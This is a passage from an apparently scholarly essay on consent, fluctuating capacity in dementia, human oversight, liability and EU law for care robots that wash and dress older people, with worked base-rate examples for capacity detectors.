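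The closest comparison may be the Law Commission's proposal to let people consent in advance to confinement. That consent would not apply if their actions clearly showed that nobody should rely on it. If the same approach governed touch, the woman's earlier consent would apply on mornings when she was passive, but not when she was pushing the robot away. Anyone who went ahead then would need another justification, such as preventing serious harm.

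### Instructions that nobody wrote

A robot may also follow instructions that its user never gave. Many robots build a profile of the user's preferences from past behaviour and adjust what they do to fit it. If a dressing robot starts with the left arm because its user pulled away less on that side last month, the profile serves as an instruction, although she has never seen it.

*Somebody That I Used to Know* (Kubota, Pourebadi and colleagues, 2021) examines the risks of personalizing robots for people with dementia. Most learning methods assume that a user's preferences and abilities stay constant, but dementia can change them within a day as well as over the years. A new robot also has no information about its user, and many methods learn by trial and error, which could harm her. The paper focuses mainly on robots that coach and prompt, but these problems seem worse for robots that touch,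 which should not have to wash a woman's chest to find out whether she minds.

A profile can make a confused preference permanent. Suppose the woman is lucid on 8 mornings out of 30 and chooses trousers every time. On the other 22, she passively accepts the skirt the robot holds up. If the software counts every morning equally, it will record a 73% preference for skirts. It may then stop offering trousers, and she will lose the chance to correct the record. A profile can also preserve an old preference, such as one for evening baths, long after evenings have become her worst time.

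Other people's wishes can also get into the profile. Kubota and colleagues describe a woman with diabetes and cancer who wanted more than ten ice lollies a day, and family caregivers who suggested that a robot could "be the bad guy" and refuse her. This is the caregivers' instruction, and the robot's records should not present it as her preference.

Keeping separate profiles for lucid and confused periods would help, but only if the robot could tell which period she was in. A more modest safeguard is to label each entry with its source and date, and to let the profile affect how the robot helps but never which parts of her body it may touch. Only she could extend that permission to other parts, and only while lucid. Someone could then go through the entries with her on clear mornings, in ordinary words such as "It puts your skirt on without asking, because you usually let it", so that she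 can understand what the robot does and stop it.

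## The view that a human must make the judgement

On this view, a human being must judge how the instructions of the woman of 78 apply, however carefully she prepared them. That person has to notice that she is confused this morning, know that "lovely" means she wants people to go away, and work out whether the instructions cover what is happening. A robot may pull up her sleeve, but it should not decide for itself that she has agreed to this while confused.

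Some critics go further and think that people, not machines, should do the washing and dressing. They would object to a robot washing someone even if a carer sat by the bed and made every decision.

### What a person brings to the judgement

A carer can use knowledge that nobody thought to give the robot. *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots* (Hung, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes Mr Lee, a resident of a Canadian care home with advanced dementia and no close family. He could not sign a consent form for a study of Lovot, a small companion robot on wheels. A care aide had noticed that he smiled and leaned forward when other residents played with it, and remembered that he enjoyed touching things, so the aide argued for including him. During the sessions, staff and researchers watched for signs of discomfort, such as turning away. The case is a good example of how a carer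 can make such a judgement, but it is little evidence of how often carers get it right. A mistake would also have done Mr Lee very little harm, because he could turn away from Lovot, which he could not do with a robot that was holding his arm.

A person can also take a refusal seriously in a way that a machine cannot. *In the hands of machines* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) argues that people experience getting their way as autonomy partly because another human has given weight to their wishes. A carer who keeps the woman's chest covered because she asked has respected her, whereas a robot might keep the towel in place just as reliably without anyone having respected her.

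The view seems right about respect, but a user who wants a robot's gripper off her wrist cares more about how fast it lets go than about who recognises her wishes. So the view is most convincing when applied to permission to continue. The robot should stop by itself when she objects, and a human should decide whether it may start again.

Human carers also misjudge whether a resident can consent, but a carer who gets it wrong can apologise to the resident and explain the decision to the resident's family. If a robot makes the same mistake, it can log the error and an engineer may correct it, but nobody who was present has to answer to the family for it.

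### Loneliness and objectification

Sparrow and Sparrow worry most about isolation. For many frail older people, the staff who lift, shower, dress and feed them are their only regular human contact. Sparrow and Sparrow expected managers to use robots to cut staff, whatever the designers intended, because wages made up 75 to 80% of running costs in Australian homes for people with high care needs.

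That prediction has not clearly come true. Stanford's account of Japanese nursing homes links robots to higher employment, although most of the equipment used daily there talks or senses rather than washing people. The argument also does not depend on robots being clumsy. In 2006 Sparrow and Sparrow thought it exceedingly unlikely that robots would soon play a significant part in lifting or bathing people, but a later Sparrow paper, *Robots in aged care*, concedes that such pessimistic estimates may prove wrong. If anything, a better robot makes the problem worse, because the home has less reason to send a person as well.

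Isolation also makes consent harder to check. The morning wash is often when a carer notices a bruise or hears that a resident is afraid of somebody. If only a robot washes a resident, she has fewer chances to tell anyone that she hates it.

Sharkey and Sharkey (2012), in *Granny and the robots*, add that robots could make people feel like objects. They quote Tom Kitwood, a writer on dementia care, who described objectification as treating a person "as if they were a lump of dead matter". A robot would be treating a woman this way if it rolled her onto her side while she was asking where her mother was, even if it moved her gently.

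People do this as well. Sharkey and Sharkey repeat a wife's account of visiting her husband, a very private man, in hospital and finding him almost in tears because he had been asking for a urine bottle for an hour and a half. A nurse told her not to worry, since they would have changed the sheets. A machine that he could summon might have spared him this. Sharkey and Sharkey suggest that some frail people might even prefer robotic help with toileting or bathing, and that the technology could work more as a tool than as an identifiable robot. The woman of 78 could use such a tool on a clear morning, but when she is confused she may not know that she can control it.

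### Consent to a friendly machine

People with dementia can sometimes consent to using robots. Santoni de Sio's *Consent to the Use of Companionship Robots by Mentally Disordered Persons* draws on the legal debate about sex and mental disorder to argue that people who are not fully rational or autonomous can still, under certain conditions, validly consent to activities they see as desirable.

Santoni de Sio had in mind companion robots such as the robot seal Paro, and a person can want to stroke a seal for its own sake. The same may be true of warm water on an aching back. But hardly anyone wants a pad changed for its own sake. People agree to it so that they will be dry afterwards, which takes more understanding. Even so, if the argument is right, a carer judging whether the woman has agreed should not dismiss her yes because of her diagnosis.

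*Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran et al., 2025) raises a different worry, that even well-informed people may struggle to make free decisions around a social robot. Such robots smile, hesitate or hold a person's gaze because people respond to these cues as they would to a living thing, and people may respond this way even when they know how the robot works. In one experiment the paper discusses, a robot urged people to carry on with menial tasks whenever they tried to quit. Nearly half obeyed, even though the researchers had told them they could stop at any time. Some obeyed because they believed a robot could not respond to anything unexpected. Similarly, a woman might let a robot undress her because she sees no point in arguing with it.

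Berzuk and colleagues also warn about robots that can do something but not undo it, such as handing over an object they cannot take back. A robot that could remove a woman's nightdress but not put it on again would leave her little choice but to continue. The paper's main case is a child with autism, and people with dementia may not respond in the same way, but the paper still gives a reason for someone other than the robot to check any yes the robot obtains.

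### What a machine can spare people

The case against requiring a human is strongest for washing. People with functional loss in *A robotic shower system* (2017) thought a machine would be better than a human carer because washing is so private, and they liked the idea of showering when and for as long as they wished. One participant in *Showering Barriers and Interaction Preferences of Older Adults with Mobility Disabilities* (2026) wanted to adjust the water temperature by voice.

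Embarrassment can depend on who the carer is. Participants in *Does Humanness Matter* (2025) suggested that an older man might be less embarrassed by a robot than by a female carer, and that an older woman might be uncomfortable with a young male carer. In *Informing existing technology acceptance models* (2024), some older people and carers imagined that help with hygiene would cause less shame if it came from a robot. Participants were also more willing to accept a robot if human carers were unavailable or unpleasant.

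These people were mostly imagining robots they had not used. In an experiment that one of its researchers described for the World Economic Forum (2021), 170 people also imagined an encounter. Half pictured booking an appointment about haemorrhoids with a human receptionist, and half with a robot. The research found that robots may reduce embarrassment, apparently because people think robots cannot judge them.

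In *The influence of robot anthropomorphism on the feelings of embarrassment*, Bartneck, Bleeker and colleagues (2010) had a machine ask 44 Dutch students to undress for weighing and then to take a rectal temperature. The students were aged 18 to 22, and only eight were women. Each met either a talking box of electronics, a small robot that moved its face and spoke in full sentences, or the same robot sitting still and giving short commands. The machine repeated each request up to three times if the student refused. Eighteen students stripped to their underwear, and nine completed the temperature measurement.

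The box embarrassed the students least. Among the 37 who released their videos, those with the box averaged 0.6 hand movements that signal embarrassment, compared with about 2.5 for those with the lively robot and 2.7 for those with the still one. Students also rated their own embarrassment lowest with the box, at 2.2 out of 7 compared with 2.8 and 3.2 for the robots, but that difference was not quite statistically significant. A care robot that looks like equipment may therefore be easier to undress in front of than one with a face. The experiment did not include a human nurse, so it cannot show that a machine embarrasses people less than a carer does.

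The students also believed they were alone. They had locked the door from the inside and did not know that the experimenters were watching through hidden cameras. In a pilot with the door unlocked, people had been reluctant to undress in case somebody came in. If a machine is less embarrassing because nobody is looking, having a human watch and judge consent removes much of that benefit.

### Whom older people would choose

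Surveys have not settled whether older people prefer help from a human or a robot. In *Older adults' preferences for and acceptance of robot assistance*, Smarr and colleagues (2012) questioned 21 healthy, independent people with an average age of 80. Medical Xpress (2012) reported that the participants were generally open to robots for housework and reminders but preferred human help with eating, dressing, bathing and grooming.

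People who need such help may feel differently. Lee, Yeung and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of assistance preferences of older adults with different functional dependence levels*, asked 385 people in Hong Kong aged 65 to 99 to imagine a robot that worked as well as a human, and to rate 48 tasks from "only a human" to "only a robot". The 197 independent people preferred humans for all seven personal-care tasks. The 98 who were partly dependent and the 90 who were dependent leaned towards robots for some of these tasks, including bathing. *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots* (2023) also found less aversion among people who rely on care.

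Lee and colleagues suspect that the dependent people lacked enough human help. Someone who would rather have a robot's help than wait until Thursday for a bath might still prefer a kind and punctual carer. The survey also excluded people with diagnosed cognitive impairment and did not ask about toileting, so it doesn't show what people with dementia would choose for the most intimate care.

Care workers are fairly positive about robots, but many want to supervise them. Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, showed videos of four kinds of robot to 298 people working in health care, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. None of the robots washed or dressed anyone. Participants rated robots that help patients into bed as less useful than robots that deliver supplies or measure vital signs, though only by about 0.3 points on a seven-point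 scale. One worker said staff would still have to watch the robot move the patient, so it might not save time. Many doubted that robots belonged in psychiatric care, where patients may not understand what they are. The same doubt applies to a woman who sometimes does not recognise the robot that dresses her.

### In the room, on a screen or on call

A carer in the room can judge best. She can see the woman's face, notice that the woman has stopped humming, take her hand, and finish the job herself if the robot has to withdraw. But another person is then present while the woman is undressed, and the home saves little labour. The carer could sit by the woman's head, where she would see her face but little of her body, and a towel or screen could cover the rest.

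A remote supervisor could watch several robots at once but would see only what the cameras showed. The supervisor could not feel the woman's arm stiffen or smell that the bed was wet, and might never have met her. As an invented example, if one person supervised 12 robots and each asked for approval three times during a fifteen-minute dressing, the supervisor would have 25 seconds for each of the 36 requests. Under that pressure, the supervisor would probably approve nearly everything.

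Remote approval also intrudes the most on privacy, because it sends pictures of an undressed person to someone she cannot see. Sharkey and Sharkey note that an older person might not like an operator to steer a robot around her home while she is in the bath, and that someone with Alzheimer's would probably forget the robot was watching. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* (2025) reports that care-home residents were generally willing to let a robot into their rooms but disagreed about how it should respect their physical privacy there. Blurring the picture or sending only sound would help, but it could also hide a sign of refusal, such as a hand pushing the towel away.

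If the carer is on call, nobody sees the woman until the robot asks for help. This protects her privacy best, but it leaves the robot to judge whether she is confused or objecting, a judgement this view reserves for people, and if the robot misses her refusal, no one comes. If it does call, she may have to wait ten minutes, half undressed, for a carer who is busy with someone else.

On-call help therefore seems reasonable when the robot is helping a user with her cardigan on a morning when she is thinking clearly, and a carer in the room seems reasonable when it is changing her pad while she is confused. Remote help would work best before the robot removes any clothing. Someone who knows the user could talk to her while she is still covered and then switch off the camera. The robot would have to stop and call a carer if she objected at all. This would miss a lapse in capacity if she did not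 object.

### When instructions pass from one machine to another

A person can also lose track of what she has agreed to when robots share the work. Suppose she tells one robot to help her get ready, it instructs a second to dress her, and the second instructs a third to roll her over. Haklidir argues in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) that each robot's interpretation may be reasonable while the result goes well beyond what she meant. The robot that touches her may have no information about the conditions she set.

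Haklidir proposes a score, from 0 to 1, for how far consent has weakened:

Γ = α·IR + β·Δt + γ·D + λ·A

IR is how irreversible the action is, Δt the time since the person agreed, D the number of handovers, and A how vague the permission was. Each is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the weights α, β, γ and λ add up to 1. In a worked example, a bedside robot is about to give a patient medicine three hours and three handovers after the patient agreed to "daily care". Irreversibility has a weight of 0.4, and the other three have 0.2 each. Giving the medicine rates 0.6 for irreversibility, 0.375 for the delay, 0.6 for the handovers and 0.3 for vagueness, so the weighted parts add up to:

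0.24 + 0.075 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.495

This exceeds the example's limit of 0.45, so the system asks the patient again. Moving a pillow scores only 0.215 and goes ahead.

The numbers are illustrative, and Haklidir acknowledges that choosing real ones would take empirical work. They are also poorly suited to fluctuating capacity. The example allows consent to last up to eight hours, so if the woman agreed at 8:00 and became confused at 8:12, the elapsed time would add only 0.005 to the score. Haklidir's proposed record of consent lists the permitted actions, body parts, times and exclusions, but not whether she can still decide.

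A stricter rule in the proposal matters more here because it classes physical contact with a vulnerable person as irreversible and requires direct human consent again, whatever the score. A dressing robot would therefore have to ask the person before touching her, even if another robot had passed on her permission. Someone would still need to judge her answer when she is confused.

### Who answers for a wrong judgement

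Londoño and colleagues surveyed workers, several of whom asked who would be to blame if a robot hurt someone. The answer will often depend on who made which decision, for example if the robot washes the woman after she has refused and she had the capacity to refuse.

A carer who was in the room and let the robot continue could be liable for battery unless she held the reasonable belief required by the Mental Capacity Act. A remote supervisor would presumably have to show that such a belief was reasonable after watching 25 seconds of video. It would be unfair to blame only the supervisor, who did not choose to watch 12 robots at once.

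If a robot makes the judgement, the care provider will usually be the easiest party to hold responsible, and probably the fairest, since it chose to let the robot do so. In England an employer is normally liable for wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work, and it can also be liable for negligence in how it sets up and staffs a service. Care regulations also require providers to obtain consent or follow the Mental Capacity Act, and the regulator can prosecute those that do not.

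The manufacturer is responsible if the robot was defective, for example if it ignored a clear pull on the sleeve. In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability for defective products to software and AI, and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. Claimants do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but they must show damage that the directive covers. Psychological harm is covered only if it is medically recognised, so the woman may have no claim under the directive for a humiliating wash that leaves no injury.

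A substitute decision-maker, such as a daughter with legal authority over her mother's care, is harder to blame. She may have agreed to robot washing in general, but she did not decide that the robot should continue while her mother said no. She would be easier to blame if she knew that the robot terrified her mother and kept that from the care home.

Haklidir describes a further difficulty, which philosophers call the responsibility gap. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could fully predict. Good records would narrow the gap by showing who approved what and when, but only if someone outside the company can read them.

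### What EU law requires

EU law covers the safety of care robots better than consent to their touch. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to assess the dangers of people and robots sharing a space. As Haklidir points out, the regulation does not require a robot to check that those people have agreed to what it is doing. Data-protection law lets people withdraw consent to the use of their data, which matters for bedroom cameras, but it was not written to cover touch.

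Since February 2025, the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of age or disability in a way that materially distorts their behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A robot that used a woman's confusion to get her undressed could fall under the ban, even if its maker did not intend it to exploit her. But a court might not regard a single unwanted wash as significant harm.

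The Act also bans most emotion recognition at work and in education. This could stop a care home from using such software on its staff, but it does not protect a resident in her bedroom. Outside those settings, the Act generally classes systems as high-risk if they infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as facial movements. A robot that looked for fear in a resident's face would probably fall into this category, but the Act does not count detecting pain as emotion recognition.

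An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the start of the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emotion recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as many medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Once these requirements apply, a human overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it automatically, and override or stop it. A supervisor with 25 seconds for each request could press the stop button but would have little chance of knowing when to press it.

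## Whether a lapse in capacity can be recognised in the moment

A carer has to be able to tell whether the woman of 78 is lucid or confused at that moment, either to know whether she would fail a capacity test or to know whether her earlier instructions have taken effect. Experienced doctors find this hard, even when they can spend twenty minutes with a patient.

### How far clinicians agree

In *Consistency of physician judgments of capacity to consent in mild Alzheimer's disease* (1997), Marson, McInturff and colleagues showed five physicians videotapes of 16 healthy older adults and 29 people with mild Alzheimer's disease answering a standard interview about consent to treatment. The physicians all had experience of judging capacity in dementia and did not know who had the diagnosis. Their agreement was 98% for the healthy adults but only 56% for the patients.

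Two people who answer yes or no at random will agree about half the time, so researchers also report kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. For the patients, kappa was 0.14, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance. The physicians all watched the same tapes, so fluctuation does not explain the disagreement. They would probably have agreed even less if they had visited the patients on different mornings.

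Experts agreed more closely in *The inter-rater reliability of mental capacity assessments* (Raymont, Buchanan and colleagues, 2007), where a panel read transcripts of interviews with 40 general medical inpatients and reached a mean kappa of 0.76. A general ward probably has many patients who are plainly capable or plainly not, and these easy cases raise the average. The patients who divided the panel had cognitive abilities between those of these two groups. Someone with Lewy body dementia may spend much of her day in that middle range.

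Clinicians disagree about capacity partly because they look for different things. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (2021) cites a kappa of 0.31 among 176 clinicians who rated written cases, with the least agreement about appreciation and reasoning. It also notes that physicians give weight to different abilities, such as memory or naming things. One doctor might therefore doubt the woman's capacity because she has lost the word "cardigan", while another would consider that irrelevant. Clinicians can also disagree about wavering insight, which a lenient assessor may take as proof that the patient can appreciate her situation and a strict one as proof that she can't.

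Clinicians on a busy ward also fail to recognise some patients who lack capacity. In *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment in patients* (Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2009), a senior psychiatrist assessed patients newly admitted to a medical ward in Lausanne. Of 195 patients, 38 were unconscious or severely impaired, and the psychiatrist judged that another 14 lacked capacity. Experienced clinicians identified eight of those 14 (57%) and were right about 96.5% of the patients who had capacity. A questionnaire designed to assess capacity identified only five of the 14.

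Many doctors doubt their own ability to assess capacity. The Swiss National Science Foundation's *Better assessment of decision-making capacity* describes a survey of about 760 physicians by the bioethicist Manuel Trachsel and his colleagues. Even among those who felt strongly responsible for assessing capacity, only about a third thought they were competent to do it, and most relied on their own rules of thumb.

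### What structured interviews measure

Structured interviews replace some of those rules of thumb. In the best-known one, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, a clinician spends about 20 minutes explaining the patient's illness and the proposed treatment, asking questions, and scoring the answers for each of the four abilities that make up capacity.

The scores do not establish how much ability is enough. *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent* applied two sets of cut-offs to the same 37 patients. Thirty-one fell short on at least one ability under cut-offs based on healthy people's scores, compared with 23 under cut-offs based on expert judgement, so the results for eight patients depended on the choice of cut-offs. Amaral and colleagues add that the available instruments assess the same four abilities inconsistently.

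The Assessment of Capacity for Everyday Decision-Making (ACED) comes closer to the question of dressing. It is for people who have trouble with a task such as cooking but refuse help with it (Karlawish, 2012). The interviewer explores whether the person is able to make that particular refusal. The person can look at a summary sheet throughout, so a poor short-term memory counts against them less. The interview takes 15 to 20 minutes, though a shorter version exists, and its results are meant to guide a clinician's judgement rather than replace it.

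A robot could probably read out the ACED questions, adapted to ask about putting on a cardigan. But the interview might take longer than getting dressed. Karlawish also warns that people's trust in the interviewer can affect how they perform. If the woman is afraid of the robot, she may answer its questions less well than she would answer her daughter's.

### Why one assessment is not enough

Trachsel and his colleagues have also written about how fluctuation complicates the assessment of capacity in dementia. According to the Swiss National Science Foundation's account, cognitive abilities can vary considerably from day to day in Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. The result of one interview may therefore be out of date by the next morning. The Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences' *Medical-ethical guidelines* tell doctors to reassess capacity when there is evidence that the patient's condition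 has changed, but doctors still have to notice the change.

Clinicians can measure fluctuation with scales such as the Clinician Assessment of Fluctuation. A clinician talks to someone who knows the patient, rates how often confusion comes on and how long it lasts, each from 0 to 4, and multiplies the two ratings. A score of 12 shows that the patient fluctuates a great deal, but not whether they are confused at a given moment.

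There is also some doubt about how long lucid periods last. *Cognitive Fluctuations and the Lucid Interval in Dementia* (2015) reviews research on fluctuations, which affect about 20% of people with Alzheimer's disease and 90% of those with Lewy body dementia. Researchers had mostly measured changes in attention and alertness. In people with either disease, attention varied more within a 90-second test than between tests hours or weeks apart, and severe fluctuation looked like a continual flicker rather than separate episodes. The review suggests that talk of "good days and bad days" may reflect how carers experience the person's behaviour.

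The review concludes that courts should be sceptical of claims that someone with dementia made a will in a lucid interval, because making a will depends on memory and planning, which seem to fluctuate little. That argument applies only partly to dressing. Agreeing to put on a cardigan takes much less memory than dividing an estate, but it does take attention, so brief fluctuations could matter more. The review also doesn't cover delirium, and it acknowledges that carers of people with Lewy body dementia report brief recoveries. The woman's capacity may well fluctuate over both long and short periods. If so, a robot that finds her lucid at eight should still keep its explanations to a sentence and ask immediately before it touches her.

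### What machines can detect

A sensor could monitor a user for changes all morning, which no clinician has time to do. Most of the relevant recent research is on delirium. For *Video-based detection of Delirium in hospitalized adults*, Mendu, Tesh and colleagues (2026) filmed 50 hospital patients for about three minutes at a time while staff tested them for delirium. Software tracked the movements of their eyes, faces and limbs in 109 videos, 20 of which showed a patient with delirium. The best model correctly identified 71% of the videos that showed delirium and 78% of those that did not.

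That is a promising result from a camera alone, but the task would be harder during dressing. The researchers left out patients in masks because the software needed to see their faces. A jumper going over someone's head also hides her face, and a robot lifting her arm would have to separate her movements from its own.

Electroencephalography (EEG) has given mixed results in detecting delirium. It records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and delirium tends to slow that activity. *Point-of-Care EEG for Non-Convulsive Seizure and Status Epilepticus* cites an emergency-department pilot in which a simplified device detected 88.9% of delirium cases and correctly ruled it out in 92.3% of other patients. In *Predicting delirium in critically Ill COVID-19 patients using EEG-derived data*, the figures were only 64.5% and 69.2%. Care-home residents are much rarer in this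 research. *Bedside EEG for rapid diagnosis of delirium* lists a 1991 study of 28 people in nursing homes and similar housing, ten of them delirious, which found the expected slowing. Someone would also have to fix electrodes to the user's head each morning, and the user might object to that more than to the robot's help with dressing.

Delirium is hardest to spot in people who already have dementia, because their usual confusion can hide a sudden change (Khan and Khan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Delirium Care*). A robot that dressed the same woman every day might have an advantage, since it could compare her behaviour that day with her usual behaviour, but none of these studies tested this.

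*Resting-state EEG features of cognitive fluctuations across the Lewy body disease spectrum* (Negida, Lageman and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to her own illness. The researchers recorded EEGs from 53 outpatients with Parkinson's disease or a Lewy body dementia, 29 of whom had cognitive fluctuations. The patients lay with their eyes closed in a quiet, dimly lit room for at least three minutes. Given a random patient who fluctuates and a random one who doesn't, a model using five EEG measures would rank the first as more likely to fluctuate 86% of the time. When the researchers tested the model on patients they had held back, it was wrong about 30% of the time, while a version using one measure was wrong about 23% of the time.

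Some of that success may come from detecting dementia rather than fluctuation, because 16 of the 24 patients who did not fluctuate had Parkinson's disease without dementia. Once the researchers adjusted for diagnosis, no measure remained statistically significant. The model also identifies which patients fluctuate, but not when they do. The researchers discarded stretches of recording in which a patient was drowsy, though a bedside detector would need to notice drowsiness.

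Studies of speech, sleep and movement have a similar limitation. *Diagnostic utility of speech-based biomarkers in mild cognitive impairment* (Jafari, Andrew and Rockwood, 2025) reviews speech analysis as a way to diagnose mild impairment. The studies in *AI and Wearables for Early Detection of Cognitive Impairment and Dementia* recorded people's sleep and movement for 3 to 56 days. Such methods could help a doctor decide whether someone has a cognitive problem, but this woman's care home already knows she has dementia.

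Disorientation, or confusion about time, place or people, shows more plainly in everyday behaviour. *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 2026) reports interviews with 14 family carers and professionals, but nobody with dementia. Interviewees described people asking the same question repeatedly, waiting for meals at the wrong time, or talking as if it were years ago. They tended to recognise disorientation from a pattern of such behaviour rather than from one mistake, so a robot that arrives at eight and immediately starts doing up someone's buttons would miss most of the evidence.

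Akinrintoyo and Salomons cite an earlier detector but did not build their own. The earlier one used location data to spot when older people strayed from their usual routes. It had about 95% detection and fewer than 3% false alarms, but it would be no use in a bedroom. Their interviewees also warned that correcting a confused person can overwhelm or anger her, and some carers deliberately let mistakes pass. A robot that noticed the woman's confusion and told her what year it was might cause the struggle it was trying to avoid.

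### Why none of these readings is capacity

A person can be disoriented and still able to decide whether to put on a cardigan. A woman who thinks it is five years ago may know that she is cold, that a machine is about to move her arm, and that she can tell it to stop. On another morning she may give the right date but mistake the robot's gripper for her late husband's hand. A robot that checked only whether she knew the date would wrongly classify her as unable to consent on the first morning and able to on the second. Delirium is a better warning sign, but a diagnosis of delirium doesn't establish whether she can make a particular decision.

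Assessing capacity also requires a judgement that no sensor can make. According to the Swiss guidelines, a finding of incapacity rests on ethical considerations about whether to deny the patient responsibility for the decision. Two people could agree on how much the woman understands and still disagree about whether she understands enough to decide.

Training software on experts' judgements of capacity would not easily solve this problem. Experts would first need to label thousands of recordings, and Marson and colleagues' five physicians could hardly agree on 29. Software trained on one strict doctor's labels would apply that doctor's standard to every user, and its accuracy figure would only measure how closely it matched that doctor's judgements.

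### A thousand dressings

Suppose someone has solved these problems and built a good detector. Of 1,000 dressing sessions, 100 fall in a lapse of capacity and 900 in a lucid period. The detector catches 90% of the lapses and wrongly flags 10% of the lucid sessions, so it raises 90 true alarms and 90 false ones, and misses 10 lapses. It classifies 90% of sessions correctly, but half of its 180 alarms are false because lucid sessions outnumber lapses nine to one.

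The effect of a false alarm on the woman depends on how the alarm is used. If it lets a carer or a robot treat her as unable to decide, she loses the final say over her own body in 90 sessions when she is lucid. Protesting may make things worse, since an angry protest can look like agitation. If the alarm only makes the robot pause and call a carer, she is delayed by ten minutes and may get angry.

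In the 10 missed lapses, the robot treats her answer as valid even though she lacks capacity. If she says yes, it undresses her without valid consent, and nobody considers whether this is in her best interests. If she says no, it may respect her refusal and leave her in a wet nightdress. A carer who realised she was confused could have found out what was frightening her.

The value of an alarm also depends on how often the user has lapses. If another resident has lapses in 10 sessions out of 1,000, the same detector raises 9 true alarms and 99 false ones, so about one in twelve is right. For someone who is confused half the time, nine in ten alarms are right. *Development of a deep learning-based prediction model for postoperative delirium* shows the same effect in real data. Its model scored 0.87 on the ranking measure that Negida and colleagues used, but only 267 of 34,550 operations led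 to delirium. Averaged over the possible alarm settings, about 4% of its warnings would have been right.

Current detectors would do worse than the hypothetical one. At the accuracy Mendu and colleagues report for delirium, a detector would raise 71 true alarms and 198 false ones in 1,000 sessions, and miss 29 lapses. Checking more often would add false alarms. If a robot checked every minute for fifteen minutes, with an independent 10% chance of a false alarm each time, 79% of lucid sessions would include at least one false alarm. The true figure would be lower because errors in real sessions tend to repeat, but a system tested once per session could still be unusable when it runs continuously.

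### What to leave to a detector

A detector could reasonably help to choose when to ask for consent, since several weeks of records might show when the woman is usually clearest. Misleading records would do little harm, because she still has to answer.

A detector could also determine when a robot slows down, repeats an explanation or calls someone. In a home where robots dress and undress eight residents each day, the hypothetical detector would call staff about three times daily, and half the calls would be unnecessary. Staff could probably tolerate that. At the accuracy of the video system, they would get four or five calls a day, three-quarters of them unnecessary, and after a month many carers would stop hurrying to respond.

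The robot should not use an alarm as grounds to override the woman's "no" or to activate an instruction to carry on despite her objections. It also should not treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that she can consent, especially just before it uncovers her. With these limits, a false alarm wastes some of her time but doesn't take away any of her rights, and she can still stop the robot if a lapse is missed.

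Asking the user directly may be more useful than any of the sensors. Before helping her dress, the robot could ask, "What am I going to help you with?" This tests whether she understands this particular act, and she could touch her sleeve if she cannot find the word. Software may be able to ask such questions and interpret the answers. *ChatGPT-4o in delirium recognition* cites a study in which an earlier model, ChatGPT-4, gave and interpreted a delirium questionnaire about as well as clinicians did. A wrong answer would be a reason to fetch a carer, but would not show that she lacks capacity.

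When the carer arrives, the robot should report what it observed, for example that the woman took much longer than usual to answer and called the gripper by her husband's name. The carer can check those observations by talking to the woman. If the robot instead reported "capacity 30%", the carer would have no way to check it and, on a busy morning, would be tempted to believe it.

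## Whether a robot can recognise a refusal

Even if a robot cannot detect whether the 78-year-old woman is confused, it might be able to recognise when she objects. That would prevent many of the worst outcomes, because a robot that lets go as soon as she pulls away can do little to her against her will. But dressing robots measure shapes and forces rather than objections, so someone has to decide which measurements count as a refusal.

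### From the camera to the sleeve

*Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* describes a robot that pulled sleeves up the arms of 12 young volunteers. The robot uses a single depth camera, which measures the distance to each surface in view and produces a point cloud, a set of points in space. Software removes the points that belong to the robot and labels the rest as cloth or arm.

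Many systems then estimate the wearer's pose. The two-armed robot in *Dual-Arm Robot-Assisted Dressing with Differentiable Clothing Simulation* (Liu, Han and Wang, 2026) locates the hands, elbows and shoulders, and tracks how far each sleeve has moved up the arm. The force-modulated system works directly from the dots. Either way, the sleeve hides more of the arm as it goes on, so the camera can miss a small change in elbow angle that makes the cloth catch.

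Force readings fill part of that gap. The force-modulated system estimates the pull at its gripper from the strain in the robot's joints. These estimates are noisy, so the software averages each one with those just before it, which can also make a brief tug appear weaker than it was.

A program called the policy takes in the dots and the force and outputs a small shift and turn of the gripper. This cycle repeats about once a second, for up to 80 steps. A person can snatch her hand back in less than one step, but the robot's arm gives a little when someone pulls on it, which makes the delay less dangerous.

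The researchers first trained the policy in simulation, on arms that never moved, and then on 192 recorded dressings of eight people in their twenties. To score the recordings, they had an AI model compare pairs of pictures and choose the one in which the jacket was closer to being on the arm. They added an equal number of comparisons that simply favoured the later picture, and subtracted a penalty for force. The score did not account for whether the person wanted the sleeve on, presumably because all eight participants did.

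### Why a withdrawn arm is ambiguous

Suppose the sleeve has reached the woman's elbow when she bends her arm and pulls it towards her chest. The force at the gripper rises to 9 newtons, a little less than the weight of a bag of sugar.

If a woman moves her arm while a robot is helping her into a cardigan, she may be refusing. Her shoulder may hurt instead, in which case she might still want the cardigan if the robot lifted her arm less. A muscle may have gone into spasm, or the cloth may have snagged on her elbow, so that any movement she makes pulls on the gripper. She may even be helping, since people who dress themselves bend their elbows to get them through a sleeve. The robot's camera and force sensor could record much the same thing in each case.

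The volunteers in the force-modulated trials produced this kind of signal. When the researchers asked them to lower their arms, some found it difficult in a long sleeve and often pulled the garment and the gripper down with considerable force. In one trial the sleeve caught beneath the elbow. Because the researchers had asked for the movement, they knew these people were willing. A robot with only the force reading could not have told them apart from someone trying to get away.

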